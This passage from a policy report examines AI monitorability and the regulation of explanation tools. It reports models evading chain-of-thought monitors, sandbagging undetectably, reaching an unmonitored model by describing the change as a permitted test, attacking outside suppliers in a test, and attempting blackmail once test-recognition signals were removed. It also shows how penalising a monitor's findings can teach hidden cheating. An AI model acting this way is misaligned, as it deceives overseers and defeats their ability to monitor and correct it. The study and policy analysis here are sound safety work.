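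All four tests measure what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. The testers told the model to hide something from a monitor only in the last test, and the UK institute did not directly test whether Astra evades monitors. In another test, which came closer to showing how the model tends to behave, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system. When the prompt did not mention monitoring, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught every successful attack. When the prompt merely mentioned that such a monitor was present, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught considerably fewer successful attacks. A monitor that also saw the model's actions still caught all of them.

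Seeing both a model's reasoning and its actions usually helps a monitor detect sabotage, because the damaging act is visible. In a separate test, Astra rarely got past a sensitive monitor of this kind, though it once sent requests to an unmonitored copy of a model by describing the change as a permitted test. Sandbagging is much harder to catch because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model intended it. On a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, the first layer of OpenAI's everyday monitoring caught almost none of either model's deliberate failures. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

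OpenAI did find one limit on evasion. When Astra had to solve hard maths problems secretly during a coding task, a monitor always noticed the extra reasoning. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the model cannot hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need no written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, argues that this conclusion goes too far. A model could write out the innocent parts of a harmful task and leave out its purpose, just as a person plotting a revolution could write down train times in a notebook that the secret police read. The maths test does not rule this out, because the monitor knew to look for irrelevant maths.

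People also disagree about why monitoring got harder. OpenAI attributes this to Astra's growing ability to work without written reasoning and is quite confident that changes to the model's design did not cause the increase in control. The commentator doubts that greater capability explains all of it, having expected Astra to manage 5 to 9 minutes of unwritten work, not 30, and points to a design called recurrent depth, which lets a model do more computation before it writes each token. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

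### Why training against a monitor can backfire

If a model is penalised for suspicious reasoning during training, it can avoid the penalty by changing what it does or by changing only what it writes, and changing only what it writes is sometimes easier.

Suppose a model earns one point whenever its code passes a test. Honest work passes 40% of the time and cheating always passes. The developer deducts a point whenever a monitor detects cheating, and the monitor catches 90% of cheats that the model writes about but only 5% of those it doesn't mention. The average scores are then:

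- **Honest work:** 0.4 points
- **Cheating and writing about it:** 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points
- **Cheating without mentioning it:** 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 points

Training strengthens whatever scores best, so the penalty pushes the model towards cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning, even if the model never plans to hide anything. Without the penalty, cheating would score 1 whether or not the reasoning mentioned it, and the model would gain nothing by leaving it out. The penalty therefore removes the evidence that would have revealed the cheating to the developer, while the cheating continues. If the monitor also caught unmentioned cheating 90% of the time, honest work would score best, so the problem comes from penalising what the monitor sees when it misses so much.

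This is one reason researchers have treated readable reasoning as easy to lose. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* cites a 2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, that called such reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra. Yet Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models, and the company was still investigating why. The commentary suggests that newer training data may contain many descriptions of developers monitoring chain of thought, which would give a model another way to learn about the monitoring.

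Training can change internal readouts too. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when its work was interrupted. Afterwards, words such as "honestly" and "ethical" became more common in the lens even without interruptions, and the model's score on a test of dishonesty fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed the signals for those words, the score rose to 0.22. Here the change in the readout accompanied a real improvement in honesty, but that might not hold if a developer trained a model directly to produce reassuring readouts.

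### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises when it is being tested. The model may then behave differently, and if it does, good behaviour in the test is poor evidence of how it will behave with customers.

Developers can check whether a model's reasoning mentions that it is being tested. Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In one exercise, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one, Astra mentioned that it was being tested. GPT-5.5 had done so in 27.7% at the first setting. (Apollo could not compare Astra with Sol on this measure because it had no access to Sol's reasoning.) Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rate of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the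 model's alignment, meaning how well its goals match what its developer intends.

The UK institute faced the opposite problem, since Astra misbehaved in its simulation. Astra attacked outside software suppliers in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Its reasoning often included discussion of whether the environment was simulated. If it attacked only because it correctly concluded that nobody would be harmed, the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in real situations. But models in earlier incidents had wrongly concluded that parts of a real environment were simulated, so the institute could not dismiss the attacks.

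A model's written reasoning can show that it mentioned a test, but not that this changed what it did. A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Tools that examine a model's internals help with both problems, because researchers can remove the signals linked to recognising a test and run the test again.

Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a blackmail scenario. The model, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", along with "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the signals for about 30 words and word fragments associated with artificial situations. The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs, or about 7%. If the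 removal had made no difference, the chance that all 13 attempts would occur in the runs with the signals removed would be less than one in 8,000.

This is good evidence that recognising the test was one reason for the model's good behaviour. It was not the only reason, because the model still refused in 93% of the altered runs and often argued that blackmail was wrong whatever situation the model was in. The experiment is weaker evidence of what Sonnet 4.5 would do in a real office, because removing signals puts the model into a state that its ordinary training may never have produced, and all six prompts were versions of one scenario.

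### Did the tools change a release decision?

System cards now describe some of this work, so readers can check whether it affected what companies released. Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, is a typical case. During an audit episode discussed in its system card, another AI system showed Opus 4.5 made-up search results claiming that Anthropic had released unsafe models. Opus 4.5 ignored them and talked about something else. Gurnee and colleagues later used the lens to show that Opus 4.5 had recognised the results as a trick, because the readout included words such as "fake" and "injection". This explained the strange answer, but only after Anthropic had released the model.

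The transcripts from the Opus 4.6 audit predate the model's release. The readouts suggest that the model represented its own fabrications as fabrications, which would matter in deciding whether it had made an honest mistake. Anthropic released that model too, so in neither case did an explanation tool stop a release. Releasing a model after such a finding can still be reasonable, particularly if the behaviour is rare and the other safeguards are strong.

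Astra is a clearer test because the tool had become less reliable. OpenAI knew before release that the model's reasoning gave a monitor less information, but released it anyway because its alignment tests showed that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety limits. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the findings make it important to develop ways to audit a model beyond its chain of thought.

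The commentary points out a weakness in this argument. Some of the evidence that Astra is better aligned comes from reading its reasoning, so OpenAI cannot fully rely on that evidence to make up for reasoning that has become less informative. Tests based only on the model's actions don't have this problem, though evaluation awareness still affects them. OpenAI added this to the system card's list of limitations six days after release.

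The findings may have influenced smaller decisions. OpenAI extended its monitoring of Astra's reasoning and actions to all outside use in which the model operates tools. It also said it had no plans to offer a mode where the model answers without reasoning, though it did not give monitoring as the reason. For future models, it promised not to accept a further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned. It gave no figure for the limit alongside that promise, so outsiders could not yet tell when a model would exceed it.

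Outside reviewers may also see less than the developer does. When the UK institute ran long cyber tests through the same interface as customers, it found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing. A reviewer with only that access could not repeat OpenAI's checks, even if the original reasoning was reliable.

### Detecting, diagnosing and certifying

People use explanation tools to detect a problem, to diagnose a known one, or to certify that a model is safe. The evidence varies widely across these uses and is strongest for diagnosis. Once researchers have a transcript in which a model fabricated a bug or refused to commit blackmail, they can form an explanation and test it by removing the signals that supposedly caused the behaviour. They only need to be right about one case, and they can tell when the experiment fails. But most of the good examples come from developers studying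 their own models, and few outsiders have enough access to repeat the experiments.

The tools are useful as an extra layer of detection. A monitor that reads reasoning along with actions can catch sabotage that would be obvious to anyone who looked, and a probe uses little enough compute to run on everything. Both work much less well when the harmful behaviour looks like an ordinary mistake. A developer also has to measure the tools' error rates on its own model and tasks, because harmless habits set off the probes in the sandbagging game and a new model can make an old monitor less reliable.

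Certification requires much more, because a clean result has to mean that the model probably has no serious hidden flaw. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have such a flaw, and a tool detects 60 of them while wrongly flagging 45 of the 900 sound models. These numbers are invented, and they are more favorable to the tool than the results of the sandbagging game. More than half of the flagged models would be flawed, so a flag would be a good reason to investigate. But 40 of the 895 models that passed would also be flawed. A pass would lower the chance of a hidden flaw from 10% to about 4.5%, which is useful but far from a guarantee. Nobody has reliable figures for real models, and even good figures would become out of date if a developer trained its models to pass.

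## What laws and regulators ask for now

The main rules in the United States and the European Union require companies to give reasons, collect evidence or follow a process, and mostly let them choose their own tools. None requires developers to certify models with a particular explanation tool. The closest to such a requirement is a voluntary European code, under which developers give outside evaluators access to a model's chain of thought if it has one.

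### Four kinds of rule

Rules in other industries fall into four broad kinds, and an inspector has to check something different under each:

- **Prescriptive rules** name the technique or design. If the law requires an airbag in every new car, an inspector looks for the airbag.
- **Outcome-based rules** set a result and leave the method open. Public drinking water in the US may contain at most 10 micrograms of arsenic per litre. An inspector measures the water, and the supplier can meet the limit with a filter or by using a different well.
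- **Management-based rules** require a firm to plan, document and check its own controls. US seafood processors must work out where contamination could occur, decide how to prevent it and keep records. An inspector reads the plan and checks whether staff follow it.
- **Disclosure rules** require a firm to provide information. Food companies must print the sugar content on the packet, but they can sell food with as much sugar as they like.

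A rule is prescriptive if its text names an explanation technique and requires companies to use it. A rule requiring banks to use SHAP would be prescriptive, but a rule requiring them to give applicants accurate reasons would be a disclosure rule, even if every bank used SHAP to comply.

### Reasons for people who are turned down

US lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, long before they used neural networks. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles applicants to the specific, principal reasons for a refusal, and these must be factors the lender actually used. Telling someone that their score was too low is not enough. The official notes suggest ways to choose the reasons but allow other methods, and they say that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

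Because lenders give so few reasons, the choice of tool matters more for models with many features. The bank in the earlier example used only income and debt, so it could list both without deciding which counted more. A bank whose model has 300 features must leave out nearly all of them, and two tools that rank the features differently could produce letters with no reason in common. It would be hard to show that either letter broke the rule, because the rule doesn't specify how to identify the principal reasons.

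In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, took the view that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. Lenders could use tools that explain a model after the fact, but only if they could check the explanations, and the bureau warned that this might not be possible for models that are hard to interpret. This is stricter in one respect than requiring a named tool, because a lender that bought the tool but couldn't check its output would still be at fault. But a circular only interprets the law, and the bureau can withdraw it without changing the duty to give reasons.

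The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them entirely by computer. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because they failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet.

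The court ruled that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to their data. A mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation would not be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret has to show it to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see.

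The court also said, as an example, that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A lender can work this out by changing the data and running the model again, which is more reliable than inferring it from an attribution, so it can comply without SHAP or LIME. The ruling also means that a readable model does not automatically satisfy the law. A bank that sent applicants its full scorecard as a formula might still have to explain it in ordinary language.

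The EU AI Act adds two duties for high-risk systems, which include many used to judge creditworthiness or select job candidates. Neither article names an explanation technique. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it properly, and to supply instructions. "Where applicable", the instructions describe what the system can do to help explain its output, which appears to leave room for systems that can do little to explain theirs. Article 86 lets people obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the main elements of that decision.

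An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment had entered into force. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so it is unlikely to help many applicants before December 2027.

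Article 86 requires the organisation using the system to provide the explanation, although it may have bought the system and know little about how it works. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes a similar problem in Britain, where developers can pass liability on to customers who are less able to identify risks. In the EU, Article 13 partly deals with the problem by requiring developers to give their customers the information they need.

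Under California's SB 947, from July 2027, an employer that relies mainly on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone must have a person corroborate the output, for example from personnel records or witness interviews. According to Proskauer's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For The Workplace* (2026), the employer cannot use an output the reviewer cannot corroborate. The employee can also ask for a description of their own data that the system used.

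This protects employees even if nobody can explain the model, because the employer needs separate evidence for its decision. It works only if the reviewer does more than approve what the computer recommends. The law covers much less than an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2025, which would also have applied to hiring and promotion.

### How financial supervisors treat opaque models

Banks also use AI for decisions customers don't see, such as estimating how much they could lose on their loans. For these uses, supervisors want to know whether the bank has its risks under control. BIS found in September 2025 that only a few national authorities had issued specific guidance on managing such models. Many existing rules don't mention explainability, but banks have to document, validate and monitor their models, which is difficult if nobody understands how the models work.

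The paper suggests that supervisors may have to accept opaque models in return for better performance, provided banks assess the risks and add adequate safeguards. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses, it mentions restricting complex AI to certain kinds of risk or setting an output floor. A floor limits the damage from a faulty model without requiring anyone to find out why it was wrong. For example, if a standard formula requires $100 million and the floor is 70% of that, the bank must hold at least $70 million even if its AI model calculates that $50 million is enough.

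Securities regulators also treat explainability as a general aim. A summary on Mondaq describes a toolkit for supervisors from their global body, the International Organization of Securities Commissions. The toolkit lists explainability and interpretability among its principles, and advises supervisors to consider how complex a system is, how closely people oversee it and how much harm it could cause. It names some techniques for reducing invented answers from chatbots, but only as things a supervisor can look for, and warns that they do not remove the risk.

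### The EU code for the most advanced models

People who score badly under a credit model can ask for reasons, but a person harmed by a weapon or cyberattack that a chatbot helped create needs the developer to have prevented the harm. The EU AI Act therefore requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. An optional code of practice sets out one way to do this. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

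The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is mainly management-based. A developer that signs the code writes a safety framework, defines measurable levels of risk, evaluates its model and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must reduce the risk before proceeding. When deciding what is acceptable, the developer must leave a margin in case people get around its safeguards.

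Some duties are closer to outcome-based rules. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including jailbreaks, though the code sets no maximum attack success rate. The developer must also compare the risk with its safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities, which is close to the comparison needed to measure how effective a control is. Other requirements make the results easier to check. For example, the developer must provide at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that readers don't see only examples the developer picked.

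The measures on evaluation, safeguards and reporting do not name interpretability as a method that developers must use. Their examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, red-teaming and studies of human uplift. Chain of thought appears several times, but mostly as an option:

- **Monitoring after release:** developers must take into account a list of example methods, one of which is to monitor hidden chains of thought.
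- **Safeguards:** the examples include removing training data that could make a model's reasoning unfaithful, and new ways to make the reasoning transparent.
- **Reporting:** developers must report changes that affect how risks are managed. A chain of thought that people find harder to read is one example.
- **Outside evaluation:** developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the chains of thought of their most capable released models, "if available".

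Only the last of these requires a particular kind of explanation, and it exempts models that are similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe. It would still give an evaluator with access under the code a good argument for seeing the original reasoning, not just the incomplete summaries that the UK AI Security Institute got from Astra.

However, the duty does not require developers to keep a model's reasoning faithful or readable, and they have nothing to share when a model writes no reasoning, as sometimes happened with Astra. If later models do more of their work without writing out their reasoning, developers could comply fully while evaluators learn less.

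The code could also come to require explanation tools without an amendment. Evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art", so if developers and researchers came to treat an interpretability method as good practice, a company that ignored it might find it hard to defend its evaluation. The code's introduction also recognises alternatives that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently, which would help a company that could get the same result without the method. It would be hard to argue from current evidence that any particular explanation tool is already part of the state of the art.

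Under the code, developers must give the AI Office, the EU body that enforces these rules, a report on each model by the time they put it on the market, but they don't need advance approval. The office can let a developer submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the developer provides a shorter version first. Officials may therefore not see the full evidence until after customers have started using the model.

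Incident reports have stricter deadlines. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. OpenAI took much longer to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach. But reports under the code go to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities, so the deadline would not have guaranteed that Services Australia heard sooner.

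Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that these powers are not enough because companies still decide what to disclose and what counts as an adequate justification. For example, OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested what Astra could do. This is cautious, because it assumes the model could have done the tasks it refused, but it is still a judgement, and it can look like a technical detail. Lena wants the office to publish a list of the points where developers make such choices, so that developers have to explain each choice and outsiders can compare them.

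The office also needs people who can assess the evidence. In July 2025, the experts who led drafting of the chapter called for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations, but warned that hundreds of models could soon meet the Act's threshold for computing power.

### US state laws and a federal promise

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover how the company assesses catastrophic risks, how it decides whether its safeguards are adequate, and how it uses outside assessors. The company must also publish a report when it releases a new model. The law therefore combines disclosure with management-based duties, and it does not specify any explanation technique.

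A company can still bind itself to use a particular explanation tool. If it promises in its framework to monitor chains of thought, it must do so until it changes the framework, and it must publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days. A promise made elsewhere, such as the one about monitorability in Astra's system card, may be less binding.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, but it defines them narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and deception of the developer counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face probably would not qualify, since it injured nobody and happened during a hacking test. It fits the EU code's "serious cybersecurity breach" much better.

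New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois' SB 315 goes further on verification by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, a lawyer's guide for developers and their business partners.

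The Illinois audits will be compliance audits. If an auditor checks only whether a company followed the law and its own framework, a company with a weak framework could pass. But an audit would still catch a company that didn't follow its own procedures, which outsiders can rarely detect now.

California has since passed two laws on AI assessors and auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. These laws address a weakness in rules that rely on outside verification, which is that a developer could choose an assessor that depends on it for future work.

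Tam describes a largely voluntary approach at the federal level. In September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court. Members of both parties in Congress have proposed bills requiring audits and evaluations before release, but none has become law.

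### Where the rules name a technique

The table classifies each rule by its main features as of late 2026.

| Rule | Status | Kind | Explanation technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit refusals (Regulation B) | In force | Disclosure | Sample methods for choosing reasons, all optional |
| GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22 | In force | Disclosure | None required; the effect of different data is one option |
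| EU AI Act, Article 13 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Outcome-based and disclosure | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Depends on the high-risk category | Disclosure | None |
| California SB 947 (dismissal and discipline) | From July 2027 | Management-based and disclosure | None mentioned in Proskauer's summary |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Mainly management-based | Chain-of-thought access for outside evaluators if available; other uses optional |
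| California SB 53 | In force | Disclosure and management-based | None |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in 2026 | Management-based, for assessors | None mentioned in official descriptions |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Disclosure and management-based | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Disclosure and management-based | None mentioned in legal summaries |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Management-based | None mentioned in press reports |

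The rules in the table about individual decisions require an explanation but don't specify a technique for producing it. Those about advanced models mostly require a company to justify its own decision to release the model. A developer can do that with red-team results and incident records, without explaining how the model produced any particular answer.

### Two assessments from November 2026

The UK has a respected testing institute but no law on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. On 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the country's safeguards:

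1. No definitions of acceptable harms and levels of risk
2. No legal power to obtain access to models
3. No independent verification of safety claims
4. Too few controls on training, containment and internal use before release
5. No requirement for evidence of safety before release
6. No mandatory incident reporting
7. No power to restrict or stop deployment
8. Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
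9. Inadequate liability and routes to compensation
10. Too little protection for whistleblowers

The fifth gap is the most relevant to release reviews. Developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that developers use different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The second gap makes those judgements harder to check. As Martino Lena notes, Anthropic did not give the UK institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and the institute had no power to require it.

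The House of Commons committee wants a new law in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the institute. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give evidence for their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. The regulator could delay a release or suspend a service. Ministers would decide how much risk to accept, a decision that current safety cases leave to the developer.

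A significant change to a system's abilities, safeguards or use would also trigger a new assessment. The drop in refusals that SecureBio found in two models could therefore trigger one if the regulator considered the drop significant. None of this would require a particular explanation tool, and a developer could presumably offer interpretability results as part of its evidence.

California already has an AI law, SB 53, so in *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) ask how to make it work. Their report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, begins with the problem that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too soon, but serious harm may come first if they wait for better evidence. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence by having companies design their own risk controls and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies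 check their claims.

So far, California has relied more on trust than on verification. SB 53 was already in force when the state passed its laws on verification organisations and auditors. Ziosi and colleagues say California still needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models, and must ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI systems that can improve themselves without human researchers. The narrow definition of a critical incident suggests that their concern about incident information is justified.

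The Carnegie report calls SB 53 "a critical first step", though some of its contributors had reasons to favour the approach. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the 2025 state report that first proposed it. He joined Anthropic, which the law covers, after finishing his work on the Carnegie report, and the report discloses his new job. The law has been in force for less than a year, so there is little evidence yet about whether disclosure has made any model safer.

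Eight days after the Carnegie report appeared, California's governor released proposals that would rely less on companies' own standards. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that the state would set minimum standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to build its own successors. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) describes these recommendations as proposals for legislation.

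On 30 November, after the Commons report, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement on four guardrails, including human control of AI and independent checks on developers. The first guardrail in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* includes being able to "tell when it is going wrong and step in". A government could pursue that aim by requiring explanation tools or monitors that watch what a model does. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

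Reaching an agreement will be difficult, since President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. The US counterpart to the UK institute also has much less money, about $10 million a year or roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report. It would therefore struggle to examine detailed evidence on every major release, whichever kind of rule required companies to provide it.

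## Should release reviews require particular explanation tools?

The main American and European laws allow a developer to release a model without using any particular explanation tool. A legislator who wants to change that has to defend four claims:

1. Tests of a model's behaviour miss some failures that appear only outside tests.
2. Tools that examine a model's internals can reveal some of those failures.
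3. These tools are reliable enough to inform reviewers more often than they mislead them.
4. Developers will not use the tools, or will not report what they find, unless the law makes them.

People who accept some of these claims often reject others. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that tests can miss deception by a model and that tools for examining the model's internals could find it. Yet in 2025 he opposed a legal requirement to use such tools.

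### Failures that tests miss

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei says that checking a model for deceit by talking to it is like asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but you cannot rely on them. He also says that testers can tell a model is open to jailbreaks only by finding one that works, whereas a developer who understood the model's internals might be able to block all of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* adds that a model can be unreliable without being deceitful, because it inherits the blind spots of its training data and the world changes after it is trained.

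In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail only after researchers removed the internal signals linked to recognising a test. An ordinary test, without that step, would have shown a blackmail rate of zero.

That experiment also supports the claim that internal tools can reveal hidden failures. Amodei's example is weaker evidence. One team at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. He does not give a success rate or say how many teams would have succeeded without the tools.

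Reliability is the weakest part of the case for requiring particular tools. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, Anthropic had mapped at most about 3% of them. The company aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he expected a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. By his account, the tools were not ready in 2025. The later sandbagging game and lens experiments did not produce an error rate that a regulator could use.

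An unreliable tool does the most damage when reviewers skip other tests because it found no problems. Requiring the tool by law could encourage this, because a company could cite the result as proof that it had done its duty.

It is also unclear how much developers need to be forced. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* points out that Anthropic discovered the dangers of Mythos in its own tests and acted on them without a government mandate. But this is one company, and testing how well a model hacks does not require an explanation tool. Amodei expects commercial pressure to help, since some customers will pay for a model that can explain its decisions.

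A company that finds something worrying inside its model has obvious reasons to keep quiet, which is a good argument for making developers disclose their results. It is a weaker argument for requiring a particular tool, because a disclosure rule can cover whichever tools a company uses.

### Amodei in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Amodei proposed requiring companies to publish their safety practices, including how they used interpretability to test models before release. He thought this would let companies learn from one another and show which were behaving responsibly. He opposed requiring companies to use interpretability tools, "at least at this stage", because "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do".

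Anthropic was investing heavily in interpretability and hoped to profit from it, so a mandate might have given it an advantage over its competitors. That makes his opposition a little more convincing, although any developer also benefits from fewer legal duties.

By June 2026, Amodei wanted much stricter regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that the risks have become clear enough to justify going beyond transparency. He wants qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and he would let the government block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. None of the five elements of his proposal requires a particular explanation tool.

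Amodei thinks tests are ready for a mandate, although he thought explanation tools were not. Yet in the legislative framework it published that month, Anthropic (2026) described the evaluation of frontier AI as a young discipline, much as he had described interpretability. The difference may be that a law can state what a test has to establish, such as whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon, and let assessors choose the method. Nobody could yet say what an explanation tool should find inside a safe model.

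### Rudin's rule against opaque models

Rudin wants a stricter rule, but for a different kind of model. In her statement to the US Senate, she proposes banning opaque models from decisions that deeply affect someone's life, unless no readable model can match their accuracy. At a minimum, the rule would cover bail, parole, home loans and many medical decisions. She would allow exceptions for models that are 100% accurate or whose answers people can easily check.

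This would not require explanation tools. Rudin distrusts LIME and SHAP, so she would presumably oppose a law that let a bank keep an opaque model as long as it ran one of them. Her argument is partly about responsibility. A doctor who understands a risk score can decide when to overrule it instead of having to trust it, and remains accountable for the patient.

The rule's main difficulty is the condition about equal accuracy. A bank would struggle to prove that no readable model could match its own, because someone might find a better scorecard next year. If the regulator had to prove that one could, it would have to build the scorecard itself. A workable version could give outside researchers the bank's data, with customers' identities protected, and three months to match the accuracy of the bank's model. The law would also have to define "equally accurate", because even a difference of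 0.2 percentage points means 2,000 more wrong decisions in a million.

Rudin's proposal covers only tables of facts with uncertain outcomes, so it gives regulators little help with chatbots. She also wants developers to test any algorithm used in high-stakes decisions, even a readable one, and publish the results.

### A regulator who sees only part of the model

Rudin's ban would be unnecessary if a regulator could supervise an opaque model well enough without reading all of it. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, work out when this is possible. (Laura Blattner also worked on the FinRegLab study of commercial lending tools.)

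In one economic model, a lender builds a credit score from many features to predict repayment as accurately as possible. A regulator has a slightly different goal, such as smaller gaps between racial groups or fewer losses in a recession. The regulator cannot understand the whole score and sees only a simplified explanation, the weighted sum of a few features that comes closest to the lender's scores.

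The regulator can decide what the weights in this explanation must be. The lender then does whatever it likes with the rest of the model, so an applicant's final score is

*s*(*x*) = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ + *r*(*x*)

Here the *x*s are the features in the explanation, the regulator sets the *b*s, and the lender chooses *r*, the part the explanation leaves out.

The regulator could instead ban complex models, which removes *r*. It would then control the whole score, but the score would ignore a lot of useful information. Let *L* be the lender's ideal score and *G* the regulator's. If they disagree about how to score the same people, the regulator does better by allowing complex models when

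min average [*L*(*x*) − *G*(*x*) − simple sum]² < min average [*G*(*x*) − simple sum]²

A ban on complex models loses its value when the disagreement is easier to describe than the regulator's own ideal score. This happens when the best simple explanation misses less of the disagreement than the best simple model misses of the ideal score.

Suppose the lender and the regulator disagree only about home-equity credit lines, which let people borrow against their houses. In good times, having one is a sign that an applicant will repay, but in a recession it is a sign that they may not. The lender gives applicants with these credit lines a lower risk score than the regulator would like. Half of all applicants have one, and having one is unrelated to past defaults. The best simple scorecard is typically 10 percentage points away from the regulator's ideal. The table uses invented numbers to show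 how far each policy leaves the scores from that ideal.

| Size of the disagreement | Simple scorecard only | Complex model, explanation covers past defaults | Complex model, explanation covers credit lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10 points | 5 points | 0 |
| 30 points | 10 points | 15 points | 0 |

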